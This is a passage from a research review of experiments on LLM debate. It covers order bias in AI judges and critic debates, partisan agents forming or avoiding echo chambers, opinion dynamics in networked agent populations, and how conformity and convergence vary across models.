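The correction can make a large difference. In Ye and colleagues' data, swapping the answers changed 18% of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts and 22% of GPT-4o's. But GPT-4-Turbo also changed 14% of its verdicts when nothing had changed, compared with 7.5% for GPT-4o. Subtracting these rates leaves an order bias of about 4 percentage points for GPT-4-Turbo and 15 for GPT-4o, an almost fourfold difference between two judges with similar consistency rates.

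The same calculation could answer much of the question of whether debate strengthens bias. The excess is the agreement between identical debates minus the order consistency. If order consistency fell from 0.77 to 0.67 while agreement between identical debates fell from 0.95 to 0.85, the excess would stay at 0.18, and there would be no evidence that bias had grown. If identical debates still agreed 95% of the time, the excess would rise to 0.28. In noisy debates, the excess can understate the bias, because a random change in the verdict sometimes cancels a change caused by the altered prompt.

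Ma and colleagues published neither measure. They set the sampling temperature to 0.01, which keeps randomness low but may not eliminate it. Small differences can also accumulate in a debate, since each message responds to the ones before it. Even perfectly repeatable verdicts would not prove that a judge is unbiased. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had almost perfect test–retest reliability (0.992) but also one of the strongest order biases in the study.

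How much either kind of instability matters depends on the answers being compared. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that much of the measured inconsistency often comes from close comparisons, which matter least for ranking the models that wrote the answers.

The judges in these debates are also fairly old models. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for five models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two older ones. None of the five showed a clear bias towards a reported majority either, but all five turned against a better answer when padding made it longer. A debate between current judges might therefore have little order bias to amplify, but more length bias.

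### The instruction to disagree

The debates had no neutral critic for comparison, so the drop could come from the critic's instructions rather than from exchanging views. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated these two influences in a different judging task in *Beyond Consensus*. Two agents scored Korean essays and English summaries from 1 to 5, read each other's scores and reasons, and revised for four rounds. In one version, a strict judge debated a lenient one. In another, both agents had the same neutral instructions. The table gives the average scores over six models.

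| Method | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| One judge | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Strict and lenient judges in debate | 2.90 | 3.83 |
| Two neutral judges in debate | 3.25 | 3.96 |

The averages show the direction of the error as well as its size. On essays, debate between strict and lenient judges lowered the average by 0.45 points compared with one judge, while debate between neutral judges lowered it by only 0.10. The final scores from the strict and lenient judges were well below the midpoint of the scores they gave separately, so the strict judge had more influence. On summaries, debate between neutral judges barely changed the average score or the typical error.

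Song and colleagues' results show that assigned roles can bias a panel of judges much more than the exchange itself does. However, they did not test the four biases above, and a strict judge differs from a critic that must object. Replacing the critic in Ma and colleagues' debates with a neutral second judge would test whether the assigned role also biases those debates much more than the exchange does.

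### A further judge instead of a debate

Ma and colleagues also tried a setup without debate, in which two to four models evaluate the answers independently and a further judge, called a meta-judge, reads the evaluations in random order. In one version the meta-judge selects the best evaluation, and in the other it draws on all of them to reach its own verdict.

Having a further judge read the other judges' evaluations lowered consistency by only 0.014 on average compared with a single judge, about a sixth of the drop in debate. Order consistency did not change significantly. The further judge was slightly less consistent overall than a single judge when it read two evaluations, but not significantly different when it read three or four. Ma and colleagues' own test found no significant difference between having this judge write a new verdict and having it select one (p = 0.076), although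 they say that writing a new one reduces bias more.

The best results were for order consistency, when the further judge read four evaluations and wrote its own verdict. On the CALM pairs, order consistency rose from 0.793 to 0.854 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.809 to 0.859 for DeepSeek-V3, but stayed at 0.82 for Llama. Over both question sets, the improvement was barely significant (p = 0.046), and about one of the 24 tests would reach that level by chance. Less noise could also explain the improvement, because random errors partly cancel when a judge combines several independent evaluations.

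The further judge may be steadier because it has not already given a verdict that others are challenging. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave models the same conflicting answers either as a user's follow-up challenge to the model's own answer or side by side, with a request to choose the more accurate one. Models accepted the challenging answer more often when it came as a follow-up, and detailed reasoning made them more likely to accept it, even when the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. The eight models included GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, which were also in Ma and colleagues' debates. However, the critics in those debates were other referees, and models may defer more to users.

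The comparison also favours the further judge because none of the evaluations it reads comes from an agent told to disagree. *SLMJury* (2026) compared debate with independent verdicts from small models on questions with definite answers. Every debating group was less accurate than its best member judging alone, by 0.69% to 3.29%. The best majority vote of three independent judges was only 0.06% more accurate than the best single judge.

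### A critic corrected for order bias

If critics make verdicts less stable, a critic that ignores the order of the answers might do less harm. Ma and colleagues tested this with PINE, a method introduced in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024).

A typical language model processes each word using only the words before it. It therefore uses the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. It also encodes the position of each word. PINE lets the model use each answer when processing the other, and arranges the answers by a computed importance score instead of their order in the prompt. This makes the model's output independent of the original order without retraining, but it requires extra computation.

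Ma and colleagues applied PINE to Qwen1.5-32B and used the resulting model as the critic for two judges. The last column shows order consistency in round 3 when the critic was an ordinary copy of the judge.

| Judge and question set | Alone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, ordinary copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, MT-Bench | 0.793 | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.831 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CALM | 0.793 | 0.786 | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.692 |
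| Llama 3.3 70B, MT-Bench | 0.814 | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.821 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CALM | 0.823 | 0.781 | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.690 |

With PINE, consistency rose in every later round, and in three of the four cases it ended above the rate for the judge alone. Llama on the CALM pairs remained less consistent than it had been without a debate.

A simple averaging model shows why the effect could build up. Suppose a judge scores answer A two points above B when A comes first, but scores them equally when B comes first. The corrected critic puts A one point ahead in both orders. If the judge moves a quarter of the way towards the critic in each round, its two-point gap between the orders shrinks to 1.5, 1.1 and then 0.8. A critic with the same order bias as the judge would leave the gap at two points in every round. In practice, the corrected critic also reads the judge's evaluation, which depends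 on the order, so it could still pick up some order bias.

The build-up is small, however. Each rise between rounds is one to eight verdicts, and ordinary critics sometimes had a similar effect. When Llama criticised GPT-4o-mini on MT-Bench, order consistency rose from 0.744 in round 1 to 0.765 in round 3, a larger rise than with PINE on the same questions. PINE differed more from ordinary critics in round 1, when it caused little or no drop in consistency.

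That difference may come from the model rather than the correction. Qwen1.5 is older than the other critics, and its objections may have been less persuasive. Ma and colleagues did not run Qwen1.5 without PINE, a test that would have separated the two explanations. Weak objections could explain why there was little drop, but they would not so easily explain why GPT-4o-mini became more consistent than it was alone.

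Giving a further judge PINE's evaluation along with the others made little difference. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own verdict after reading four evaluations, adding PINE's as a fifth changed order consistency from 0.819 to 0.817 on MT-Bench and from 0.854 to 0.863 on the CALM pairs. Further judges that selected an evaluation chose PINE's less often than chance would predict. The further judges also read PINE's evaluation only once, alongside those from other models, so it could not pull them towards the same verdict round after round.

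## Debates among like-minded agents

Unlike an AI judge and its critic, agents that share a political position have no opponent, so their debates show how repeated exchange affects a bias they all hold. When people with the same politics talk among themselves, their views often become more extreme, and researchers have asked whether this also happens with simulated partisans.

### What happens among people

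Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, reports that in experiments on group discussion, members tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. People who tentatively favour gun control, for example, are likely to favour it more firmly after talking to one another. Sunstein gives two main causes. One is social influence, since people learn from what others say and care what others think of them. The other is a limited pool of arguments. A group that leans one way mostly produces arguments for that side, so its members hear new reasons to strengthen their view and few reasons to moderate it.

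In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied 63 Colorado citizens who discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, reports that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike, so people were not just performing for the group.

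Taubenfeld and colleagues compare their agents with the people studied in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers* (Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley, 2023), which involved 724 supporters of Britain's Labour and Conservative parties. Most spent half an hour on Zoom, in groups of six to eight, discussing a government plan to tighten asylum rules. The researchers randomly assigned people to a group from their own party or an even mix of both. Facilitators let the conversation run and did not tell participants which party the others supported.

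Before the discussion, Conservatives rated their support for the plan at 7.8 out of 10 on average and Labour supporters at 2.2. Afterwards, the gap between the parties was well over one point wider in the like-minded groups than in the mixed ones. Hobolt and colleagues also measured how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other, on a 100-point scale. This difference rose by 2.0 points in the like-minded groups and fell by 3.2 in the mixed ones, leaving it about 5 points larger in the like-minded groups. Most of the effect came from the mixed groups becoming less hostile.

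Like-minded people do not always polarise. Hobolt and colleagues cite studies in which discussion made like-minded groups less extreme when the organisers encouraged respect and openness to other opinions. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, found a similar result for factual questions, such as how much unemployment changed under President Obama. Participants answered, saw the answers of others from their own party and could then revise their own. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, their beliefs became 35% more accurate. The two parties' beliefs also moved closer together, although the parties had no contact. However, the participants had a reason to be accurate, which people arguing about politics may lack.

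### More extreme, still apart or in agreement

The gap between like-minded and mixed groups can widen without anyone becoming more extreme. The table starts from the British averages and shows three possible outcomes for like-minded groups. The final figures are invented.

| Outcome | Conservatives | Labour | Gap | Average distance from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 7.8 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
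| Becoming more extreme | 8.3 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Staying apart | 7.8 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Agreeing on a default view of 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Suppose that mixed groups moved to 7.3 and 2.7, a gap of 4.6. Like-minded groups whose members had not changed their minds would then end with a gap one point wider than that of the mixed groups.

The results for agents and people are hard to compare directly, because Taubenfeld and colleagues measured whether agents' ratings rose or fell during a debate, while the policy result of Hobolt and colleagues is a difference between two kinds of group. A closer comparison would be to test whether Republican agents moderate less when they talk to a fellow Republican than when they talk to a Democrat. If they do, talking to like-minded partners has the same effect on agents as on people, even if all the agents drift towards the centre.

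### Same-party pairs that grew more moderate

Taubenfeld and colleagues paired each of their 40 Republican agents with another Republican. They ran these debates on GPT-3.5, with and without the American agent that represents the model's default view. In both versions, the Republicans' ratings tended to move towards that view. Pairs of Democrats also moved towards it, though they debated only with the American agent present. The prompts used the word "debate", which might invite disagreement, but Taubenfeld and colleagues saw no significant difference when they tried other words, such as "conversation".

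As in Probine and colleagues' equation, the same pull would make agents more extreme if they started on the model's side but closer to neutral than the model. The agents in this study had strongly partisan life stories, so they had plenty of room to moderate. Mildly partisan agents might have become more extreme, as in an echo chamber, even without influencing one another.

Sunstein's two causes may also be weaker in agents. Human conservatives who talk among themselves may rarely hear a good liberal argument, but a model playing a Republican has learned both sides' arguments in training and can produce either. Developers also train chat models to be polite and balanced, so the models' debates may be closer to the moderated discussions in which like-minded people became less extreme. These experiments did not test either explanation directly.

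### An echo chamber once a neutral agent joined

Bandaru and colleagues repeated the same-party debates with Llama 3.2, running ten debates for each condition and using the same outside rater as in their cross-party debates. They fitted a straight line to each agent's average score over the rounds and identified an echo chamber when the lines moved away from 4, the neutral score.

Pairs of Republican or Democratic agents debating alone rarely became more extreme. When a neutral agent joined, however, Republican pairs became more extreme on illegal immigration, and Democratic pairs on gun violence and abortion. The clearest case came from a further experiment that added gender to the personas. Two female Democrats and a female neutral agent, all aware of one another's gender, discussed illegal immigration, and all three moved away from neutral and ended with similar positions.

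The table compares these four cases with the neutral agent's position in the ordinary debates between a Republican and a Democrat, which is a rough guide to the model's default view.

| Partisans | Claim scored by the rater | Movement | Neutral agent in cross-party debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Republicans | Immigrants take Americans' jobs | Towards agreement | Closer to the Democrat |
| Two Democrats | The US should adopt strict gun laws | Towards agreement | Agreed with the Democrat |
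| Two Democrats | The US should ban "partial birth" abortions | Towards disagreement | Neutral |
| Two female Democrats, genders known | Immigrants take Americans' jobs | Towards disagreement | Closer to the Democrat |

The model's default view could explain the Democrats' movement on guns and immigration, because the model already leaned their way. It cannot explain the Republicans' movement on immigration, which went against that view. Llama's tendency to agree with whatever statement is under discussion, which Brockers and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1, might explain that movement and the Democrats' movement on guns. Neither tendency explains the Democrats' movement on abortion, so that is the best candidate for an effect of debating like-minded agents.

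Chance could also explain the echo chambers, which appeared in three of the eight combinations of party and topic tested before gender was added to the experiment. Bandaru and colleagues set no minimum slope, so even a slight slope away from neutral counted. If the two partisans' lines sloped up or down at random, both would slope away from neutral in a quarter of combinations, and this would happen in three or more of the eight about a third of the time.

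### The Republican that changed sides

The pairs without a neutral agent did not become more extreme, but not necessarily because the agents persuaded each other to moderate. In most of the Republican pairs, one agent ignored its persona and took a contrarian position. In a debate on illegal immigration, for example, the first Republican took a neutral stance, though the second speaker did so more often. An agent told to debate may argue the opposing side when its partner agrees with it.

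If both Republicans start at 6 on the seven-point scale and one moves to 4, their average falls to 5, as it would if both had moderated by one point. But the dispersion rises from 0 to 1, whereas it would stay at 0 if they had moved together. Averaging each agent's scores over many debates can hide this difference. If the first speaker moves to 4 in half of the debates and the second does so in the other half, each agent's average falls by one point, and a graph of the averages looks the same as if both had moderated by one point in every debate.

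Contrarian agents could partly explain the moderation that Taubenfeld and colleagues saw in Republican pairs. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the Republicans in that study also moderated when the American agent was present, whereas adding a neutral agent to Bandaru and colleagues' debates brought the Republicans back to their expected positions.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference between the studies may be that Taubenfeld and colleagues used the agents' private ratings, while Bandaru and colleagues used an outside model's scores. An agent trying to persuade a listener may write increasingly forceful speeches without changing its private rating.

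Partisans have a reason to do this in Bandaru and colleagues' debates because the standard instruction is to influence the neutral agent. Two partisans alone have nobody to persuade, and adding a neutral agent gives them an audience as well as a third opinion. The agents in Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates had no such task, so adding the American agent changed less.

The studies also used different models and questions. A Republican might, for example, come to see gun violence as a more serious problem while arguing more strongly against a particular gun law. Sample size matters too, because an average over ten debates has twice the standard error of an average over forty, if the debates vary equally.

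Collecting both kinds of rating in the same debates would test the first explanation. Researchers could rerun Bandaru and colleagues' debates with the same model and questions, and ask every agent for a private rating after each round. If the outside scores became more extreme while the private ratings moved towards the default view, the two studies' results would differ only because they used different measures.

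If both ratings became more extreme, the next step would be to vary the neutral agent and the instruction to persuade separately. If the effect disappeared without the instruction, advocacy would be the cause. If the effect persisted without it, whether the claim was worded positively or negatively, that would be much better evidence of an echo chamber.

### Knowing one another's gender

Bandaru and colleagues also gave every agent in a same-party debate the same gender, and in some runs told the agents one another's gender. Partisans that knew this reinforced their views more strongly and differed less from each other, and the neutral agent was more likely to side with them.

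In debates between Republican and Democratic agents, knowing the others' gender had nearly the opposite effect. When three female agents discussed immigration, the Republican and the Democrat held more consistently opposed views if they did not know one another's gender. Female Republicans generally took more conservative positions than male ones, by an average of 0.32 points when genders were known. But they moved left when both other agents were male, and female Democrats sometimes moved further left in the same situation.

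One explanation for both results is that the information makes agents respond more to one another, which strengthens agreement among allies and softens conflict among opponents. This effect may not depend on gender. In at least one of the comparisons, the agents also learned one another's names, and being able to tell the speakers apart might be enough to change the conversation. Giving agents only names would separate the effect of names from that of gender information.

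The differences between male and female groups are weaker evidence about echo chambers. On abortion, the two male Republicans had median scores of 6.43 and 6.79, and the two female Republicans 5.64 and 5.82. The rater scored agreement with a ban, so the men supported the ban more strongly, although Bandaru and colleagues describe this as stronger male support for abortion. On immigration, the female Democrats had medians of 2.78 and 2.35, and the male Democrats 3.47 and 3.01. Both differences are statistically significant, but the medians don't show how far agents moved during the debates, so the gaps could already have existed in their opening statements.

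### One hundred agents on a network

In a larger population, like-minded agents can remain separate from everyone else simply because few links connect them to other agents. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, controlled this separation directly. Their 100 agents discussed the old puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Each agent began by either strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing that it does, on a scale from 0 to 6.

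The researchers built each network by adding agents one at a time. A new agent links to an existing agent i with a probability proportional to

h × kᵢ if they are in the same group, and (1 − h) × kᵢ if they are not.

Here kᵢ is the number of links that agent i already has, so well-connected agents attract more links. The number h is the homophily of the network. When h is 1, agents link only to their own group; when it is 0, they link only to the other group; and when it is 0.5, they have no preference. The links then stay fixed, so agents cannot drop neighbours they disagree with.

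In each of 100 rounds, every agent hears an argument from one randomly chosen neighbour and accepts, rejects or ignores it. Accepting moves the agent's opinion one point towards the neighbour's, and rejecting moves it one point away. If the agent rejects the argument, the neighbour can respond and may also change its own opinion. If the two agents already hold the same opinion, neither moves.

With two groups of 50, agents running Llama 3.2 left the extremes within about 20 rounds when homophily was 0 or 0.25, and most ended up agreeing or mildly agreeing with the statement. At 0.5 and 0.75, the shift was slower and varied more between runs. At 1, several opinions remained after 100 rounds. Agents running Gemma 3 stayed split almost exactly in half at every level of homophily.

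The experiment cannot show like-minded agents becoming more extreme, because they all start at the ends of the scale. A Gemma agent at 0 that rejects every argument stays at 0, however much firmer its view becomes. Some changes may also go unrecorded, because the prompt lets agents "ignore" their original opinion, but the simulation treats that reply as ignoring the other agent's argument and leaves the opinion unchanged.

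The movement at h = 1 is also puzzling. Cau and colleagues say that agents at this level interact only with like-minded agents, yet some of their Llama agents moved towards the middle. Under the published rules, no opinion could change if each group were unanimous and had no links to the other. Perhaps the small starting network linked the two groups, or the program differed from the published rules. Either way, this result is not evidence that like-minded agents moderate one another.

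### What happens to a minority

Cau and colleagues then made the agreeing group smaller, at 30 or 10 agents out of 100. Homophily affects a small group and a large one very differently. Suppose that 10% of agents agree, h is 0.75 and all existing agents are equally well connected. A new agent from the majority then makes only about 4% of its links to the minority, since

(0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9) ≈ 0.04.

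A new agent from the minority still makes 75% of its links to the majority. Minority agents therefore hear from the majority all the time, while most majority agents rarely hear from the minority.

At h = 0, by contrast, the 90 disagreeing agents link only to the ten agreeing ones, so at the start every argument they receive is for agreement. This explains how ten Llama agents could shift most of a population of 100 to their side. It is an extreme case of unequal reach, so it does not show that small minorities are generally persuasive.

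In a second version, agents also saw how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. The table shows which way opinions shifted in populations with a 10% minority. Gemma agents hardly changed their opinions when they couldn't see the distribution.

| Homophily | Llama | Llama, neighbours' opinions shown | Gemma, neighbours' opinions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mostly agreement | Mostly agreement | Large shift towards agreement |
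| 0.25 to 0.75 | Mostly disagreement | Mostly agreement | Disagreement, close to 90% |
| 1 | Disagreement | Disagreement | Disagreement, close to 90% |

Gemma agents seem to conform to their neighbours. With a 30% minority, they moved towards agreement at both h = 0 and h = 0.25. According to the link formula, at h = 0.25 agreeing agents make up more than half of a typical majority agent's neighbours when the minority is 30%, but less than half when it is 10%.

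The same pattern appears in the records of single conversations. A disagreeing agent that heard an agreeing one nearly always moved towards the other's view if most of its neighbours also held that view. Gemma agents seldom did so when most of their neighbours shared their own view.

Conformity does not explain Llama's results. At h = 0.75, nearly all of a typical majority agent's neighbours disagree with the statement, yet showing agents this fact shifted the population towards agreement. A larger minority was also less effective. When it made up 30% of the population, Llama agents at h = 0.5 and h = 0.75 remained spread over several opinions. Each set of ten runs used a single network, so a chance feature of that network could have affected all ten.

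### Why agreement spread more easily

Llama agents moved towards agreement even when the population was evenly split. Cau and colleagues expected this, because earlier research had found that language models accept positive opinions more readily than negative ones. They therefore made the agreeing side the minority in the unevenly split populations.

But Llama may also favour the view that the ship stays the same. Negating the statement would help separate the two explanations, as it did for Brockers and colleagues. Cau and colleagues report that the effect of a negative wording they tried in an earlier study depended heavily on the model.

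What a simulation of an isolated minority would predict depends on whether Llama is biased toward one side of the ship question or just tends to agree with the statement it is given. If it is biased toward one side, agents on that side will gain ground however the question is worded. If it just tends to agree, the researcher's wording determines which side has the advantage.

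## How the outcome differs from one model to another

On the same networks, Llama agents drifted towards agreement while Gemma agents stayed split, so a finding about one model may not hold for another. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tested this by putting six models through the same debate on car subsidies.

### Six models, one debate

Each group had ten agents running the same model. Their personas, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical, leaned to one side without being firmly committed. The agents exchanged statements and answered the six-item questionnaire in each of 20 rounds. The researchers ran each version of the discussion five times per model.

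Every group started with a dispersion of 0.47. The table gives the average dispersion after 20 rounds under four conditions: no discussion, all agents hearing one another, agents choosing whom to hear, and group labels.

| Model | No discussion | All hear all | Chosen audience | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
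| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

(The paper gives the no-discussion result for four models only as a difference from the discussion result, so those figures may be off by 0.01.)

When all agents heard one another, every group ended closer together than it began. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents almost fully agreed by the end, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 agents kept about three quarters of their initial dispersion. The company that made the model does not explain the difference, since one Anthropic model had the lowest dispersion and another had the highest.

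### What the control changes

Agents in five of the six groups also converged without discussion. Claude Opus 5 agents converged as much alone as in debate, and dispersion among Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents fell by 0.39 with debate and by 0.31 without it. But GPT-4.1 agents diverged when alone. Discussion therefore reduced dispersion most among them, although their final dispersion alone would suggest they were among the least responsive to it.

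Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents stayed clearly further apart with discussion than without it. Hearing opponents may have hardened the agents' positions, but so may writing statements, which agents in the control did not do.

Claude Opus 5 agents may still influence one another when they debate. If agents' opinions would have become similar even without discussion, there is little disagreement for discussion to remove.

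The Friedkin–Johnsen equation, which mixes the group's opinions with each agent's first one, fitted the Claude Opus 5 discussions best in all five runs. But these agents converged just as much when they had no one else's opinion to average. Researchers who fit an equation only to discussions can therefore mistake movement that would have happened anyway for the influence of other agents.

How much a control matters also depends on the model. When Hao and colleagues repeated their no-discussion test on two other models, 12% of answers changed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% with Qwen3-Plus.

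### Where the agents end up

Dispersion does not show which side a group favours. In four of five runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best-fitting equation had all agents drifting towards −0.29, a mildly negative view of subsidies.

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, compared this kind of lean across four models by starting groups at different average opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. On debatable claims, such as ones about remote work and nuclear power, the average shifted by at most about one point with any of the models. On the claim that the earth is flat, it fell by 46 points with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and by 18 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but hardly at all with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The pull towards settled facts that Chuang and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 therefore does not occur in all models.

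### Agents with firm commitments

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also tested five of the models with committed personas. Five agents strongly supported subsidies, such as a climate scientist who considers them a moral necessity, and five strongly opposed them. All of the agents kept their positions when there was no discussion.

The table shows how far agents moved on average (displacement) and what share kept their side in discussion (side retention).

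| Model | Dispersion: without → with discussion | Displacement: without → with discussion | Side retention with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 → 0.75 | 0.19 → 0.16 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.11 → 0.17 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 → 0.50 | 0.08 → 0.24 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 → 0.39 | 0.16 → 0.33 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 → 0.18 | 0.26 → 0.51 | 60% |

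Here, discussion doubled the average displacement of the Claude Opus 5 agents. Half of them moved by more than 0.5 with discussion, and none did without it.

Side retention was 60% for the Claude Opus 5 agents, but only 20% of them crossed to the other side. The remaining 20% presumably finished at exactly neutral, which also counts as losing a side.

Agents can also move a good deal even when they all stay on their original side. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues call committed personas intrinsically stable, but Claude Opus 5 agents moved by 0.26 on average with nobody to persuade them. Displacement measures only how far agents move, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 agents tended to move towards the extremes. In discussion, the GPT-4.1 agents that supported subsidies went from an average of 0.67 to 0.91.

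*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that personas stay stable when nobody opposes them, although it shares an author, Sebastian Pokutta, with the car-subsidy study. The researchers gave seven models personas with different degrees of ADHD and had each talk to a neutral listener for 18 turns. The agents' own questionnaire scores hardly changed between turns 6 and 18. But in ratings by outside language models, the strongest personas faded by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale. The car-subsidy study relies on agents' own answers, so it could miss a similar fading in what they write.

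Yang found a similar division between models in an independent experiment. Groups of six agents exchanged written arguments for four rounds. The Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 groups nearly agreed by the end, with average final spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points out of 100. The DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Max groups stayed split, with spreads of 59 to 76. As in the committed-persona debates, recent Claude Opus and GPT models gave way and Gemini did not, though the model versions differ between the two experiments.

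A model's response to a single peer is a poor guide to whether a group of its agents will converge. Yang showed each agent one neighbour's opinion as a number and varied that number. For every 10 points it rose, DeepSeek's answer rose by 4.3 points and Claude's by only 1.5, yet it was the Claude groups that converged. The response to several neighbours' written arguments was a better predictor. Across 16 models, agents that responded more to these arguments ended closer together (a correlation of −0.70 between response and final spread).

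### Letting agents choose whom to hear

In another version of the car-subsidy debate, each agent read the others' statements, named the peers it took seriously and then heard only from them. The researchers took each agent's average opinion distance to the peers it dropped and subtracted its average distance to the peers it kept. A positive result means agents favoured like-minded peers.

The difference was 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.17 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and about zero for the other three. GPT-4.1 agents ended in two clusters, with a dispersion of 0.44, compared with 0.34 when every agent heard all the others and 0.60 when each was alone. Choosing like-minded partners seems to have weakened the moderating effect of discussion without making the agents more extreme than they would have been alone.

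Hearing from like-minded peers did not preserve disagreement among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, whose opinions had a dispersion of 0.31 with a chosen audience and 0.36 without one. The near-zero results for other models are also hard to interpret. Once a group has nearly converged, the peers an agent drops hold almost the same opinions as those it keeps, so the difference between them must be small whatever the agent prefers. Convergence could therefore cause the low score as well as result from it.

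### Group labels

Labels had a stronger effect. The researchers gave each agent a group label that matched its starting side, described the groups' positions in words, gave extra weight to an agent's own group and allowed agents to switch groups. GPT-4.1 agents polarized, going from 0.47 to 0.58. No other set of agents ended further apart than it began.

But GPT-4.1 agents reached 0.60 with no peers. The labels may have mainly stopped the two sides from moderating each other, rather than driven them apart. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found a similar effect in 12 other models. When seven peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, agents adopted it 13.3% of the time if nobody had a label, 16.4% if the peers shared the agent's meaningless colour label, and 4.2% if the peers had the other colour. Labels reduced the influence of outsiders about three times as much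 as they increased the influence of the agent's own group. Asking agents to reason before answering removed most of the effect.

The difference between debating with labels and not debating was largest for Claude Sonnet 5, whose agents ended at 0.47 with labels and 0.27 alone. In that model, the labels seem to have preserved disagreement that would otherwise have faded, perhaps by reminding agents of their starting side. The researchers introduced the label, the extra weight and the restated positions together, so their results cannot show which mattered most.

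Agents can favour their own group without their opinions moving apart. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), agents with arbitrary labels divided ten points between themselves, a member of their own group and an outsider. With only the labels to go on, GPT-4.1 agents gave their own group 1.6 points more than the outsider, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents gave 2.2 more. After ten rounds of watching how members treated one another, these gaps grew by about five points in both models. GPT-5.6 Sol agents favoured their own group at least as much as GPT-4.1 agents did, yet their opinions in the subsidy debate converged to 0.19 despite the labels.

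### Starting from neutral

The debates above began with disagreement. To test whether agents would create disagreement on their own, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues started groups at exactly 0, with personas that favoured neither side. After 30 rounds, no group had polarized and dispersion was only about 0.03, whether agents heard everyone or chose their audience. Groups with the usual mixed personas did not polarize either, even when each agent heard only the peer it found most compelling, or when the researchers made agents strongly favour arguments they already agreed with.

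Yang likewise found that none of five models moved away from a hostile neighbour's opinion. When two communities started on opposite sides, ordinary agents closed about half the gap or more, while agents instructed to show confirmation bias left it almost unchanged.

None of this rules out a biased consensus, in which a whole group drifts to one side together.

### Is giving way a fault?

An agent that abandons its side is usually a poor stand-in for a person with firm convictions. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 708 groups of four Americans discussing contested topics in posts and one-to-one chats. The spread of opinions barely changed in either their public posts or their private ratings. The researchers then gave agents the participants' profiles and opening opinions and had them hold the same conversations. The agents converged much more than the people had. Further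 training on messages written by people brought one model, Llama 3.1 8B, closer to human behaviour.

By this standard, agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol yield too easily. GPT-4.1's personas stay on their sides, but that alone does not make the model realistic. Its committed agents ended furthest apart when they heard from no other agents, so a researcher who saw them grow more extreme could mistake the model's own tendency for the influence of other agents.

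When a debate is meant to reach a good decision, an agent should give way if the other side is right. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured resistance and receptivity in 23 models. Resistance is the share of right answers an agent keeps when its peers unanimously give a wrong one, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers it corrects when they unanimously give the right one. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the share of right answers that agents gave up for their peers' wrong one ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% across models. Less accurate models gave way more often, but model size made no difference.

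Most attempts to make agents firmer also made them harder to correct. The strongest published prompt raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Asking agents to reason step by step raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6, but only on questions they could usually work out for themselves.

The question of car subsidies has no agreed right answer, so how often Claude Opus 5 agents kept their side cannot show whether they responded to good arguments or simply to opposition. Giving one side deliberately weak arguments could test this, because an agent with good judgement should then leave that side more often than the other.

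### How far the results carry

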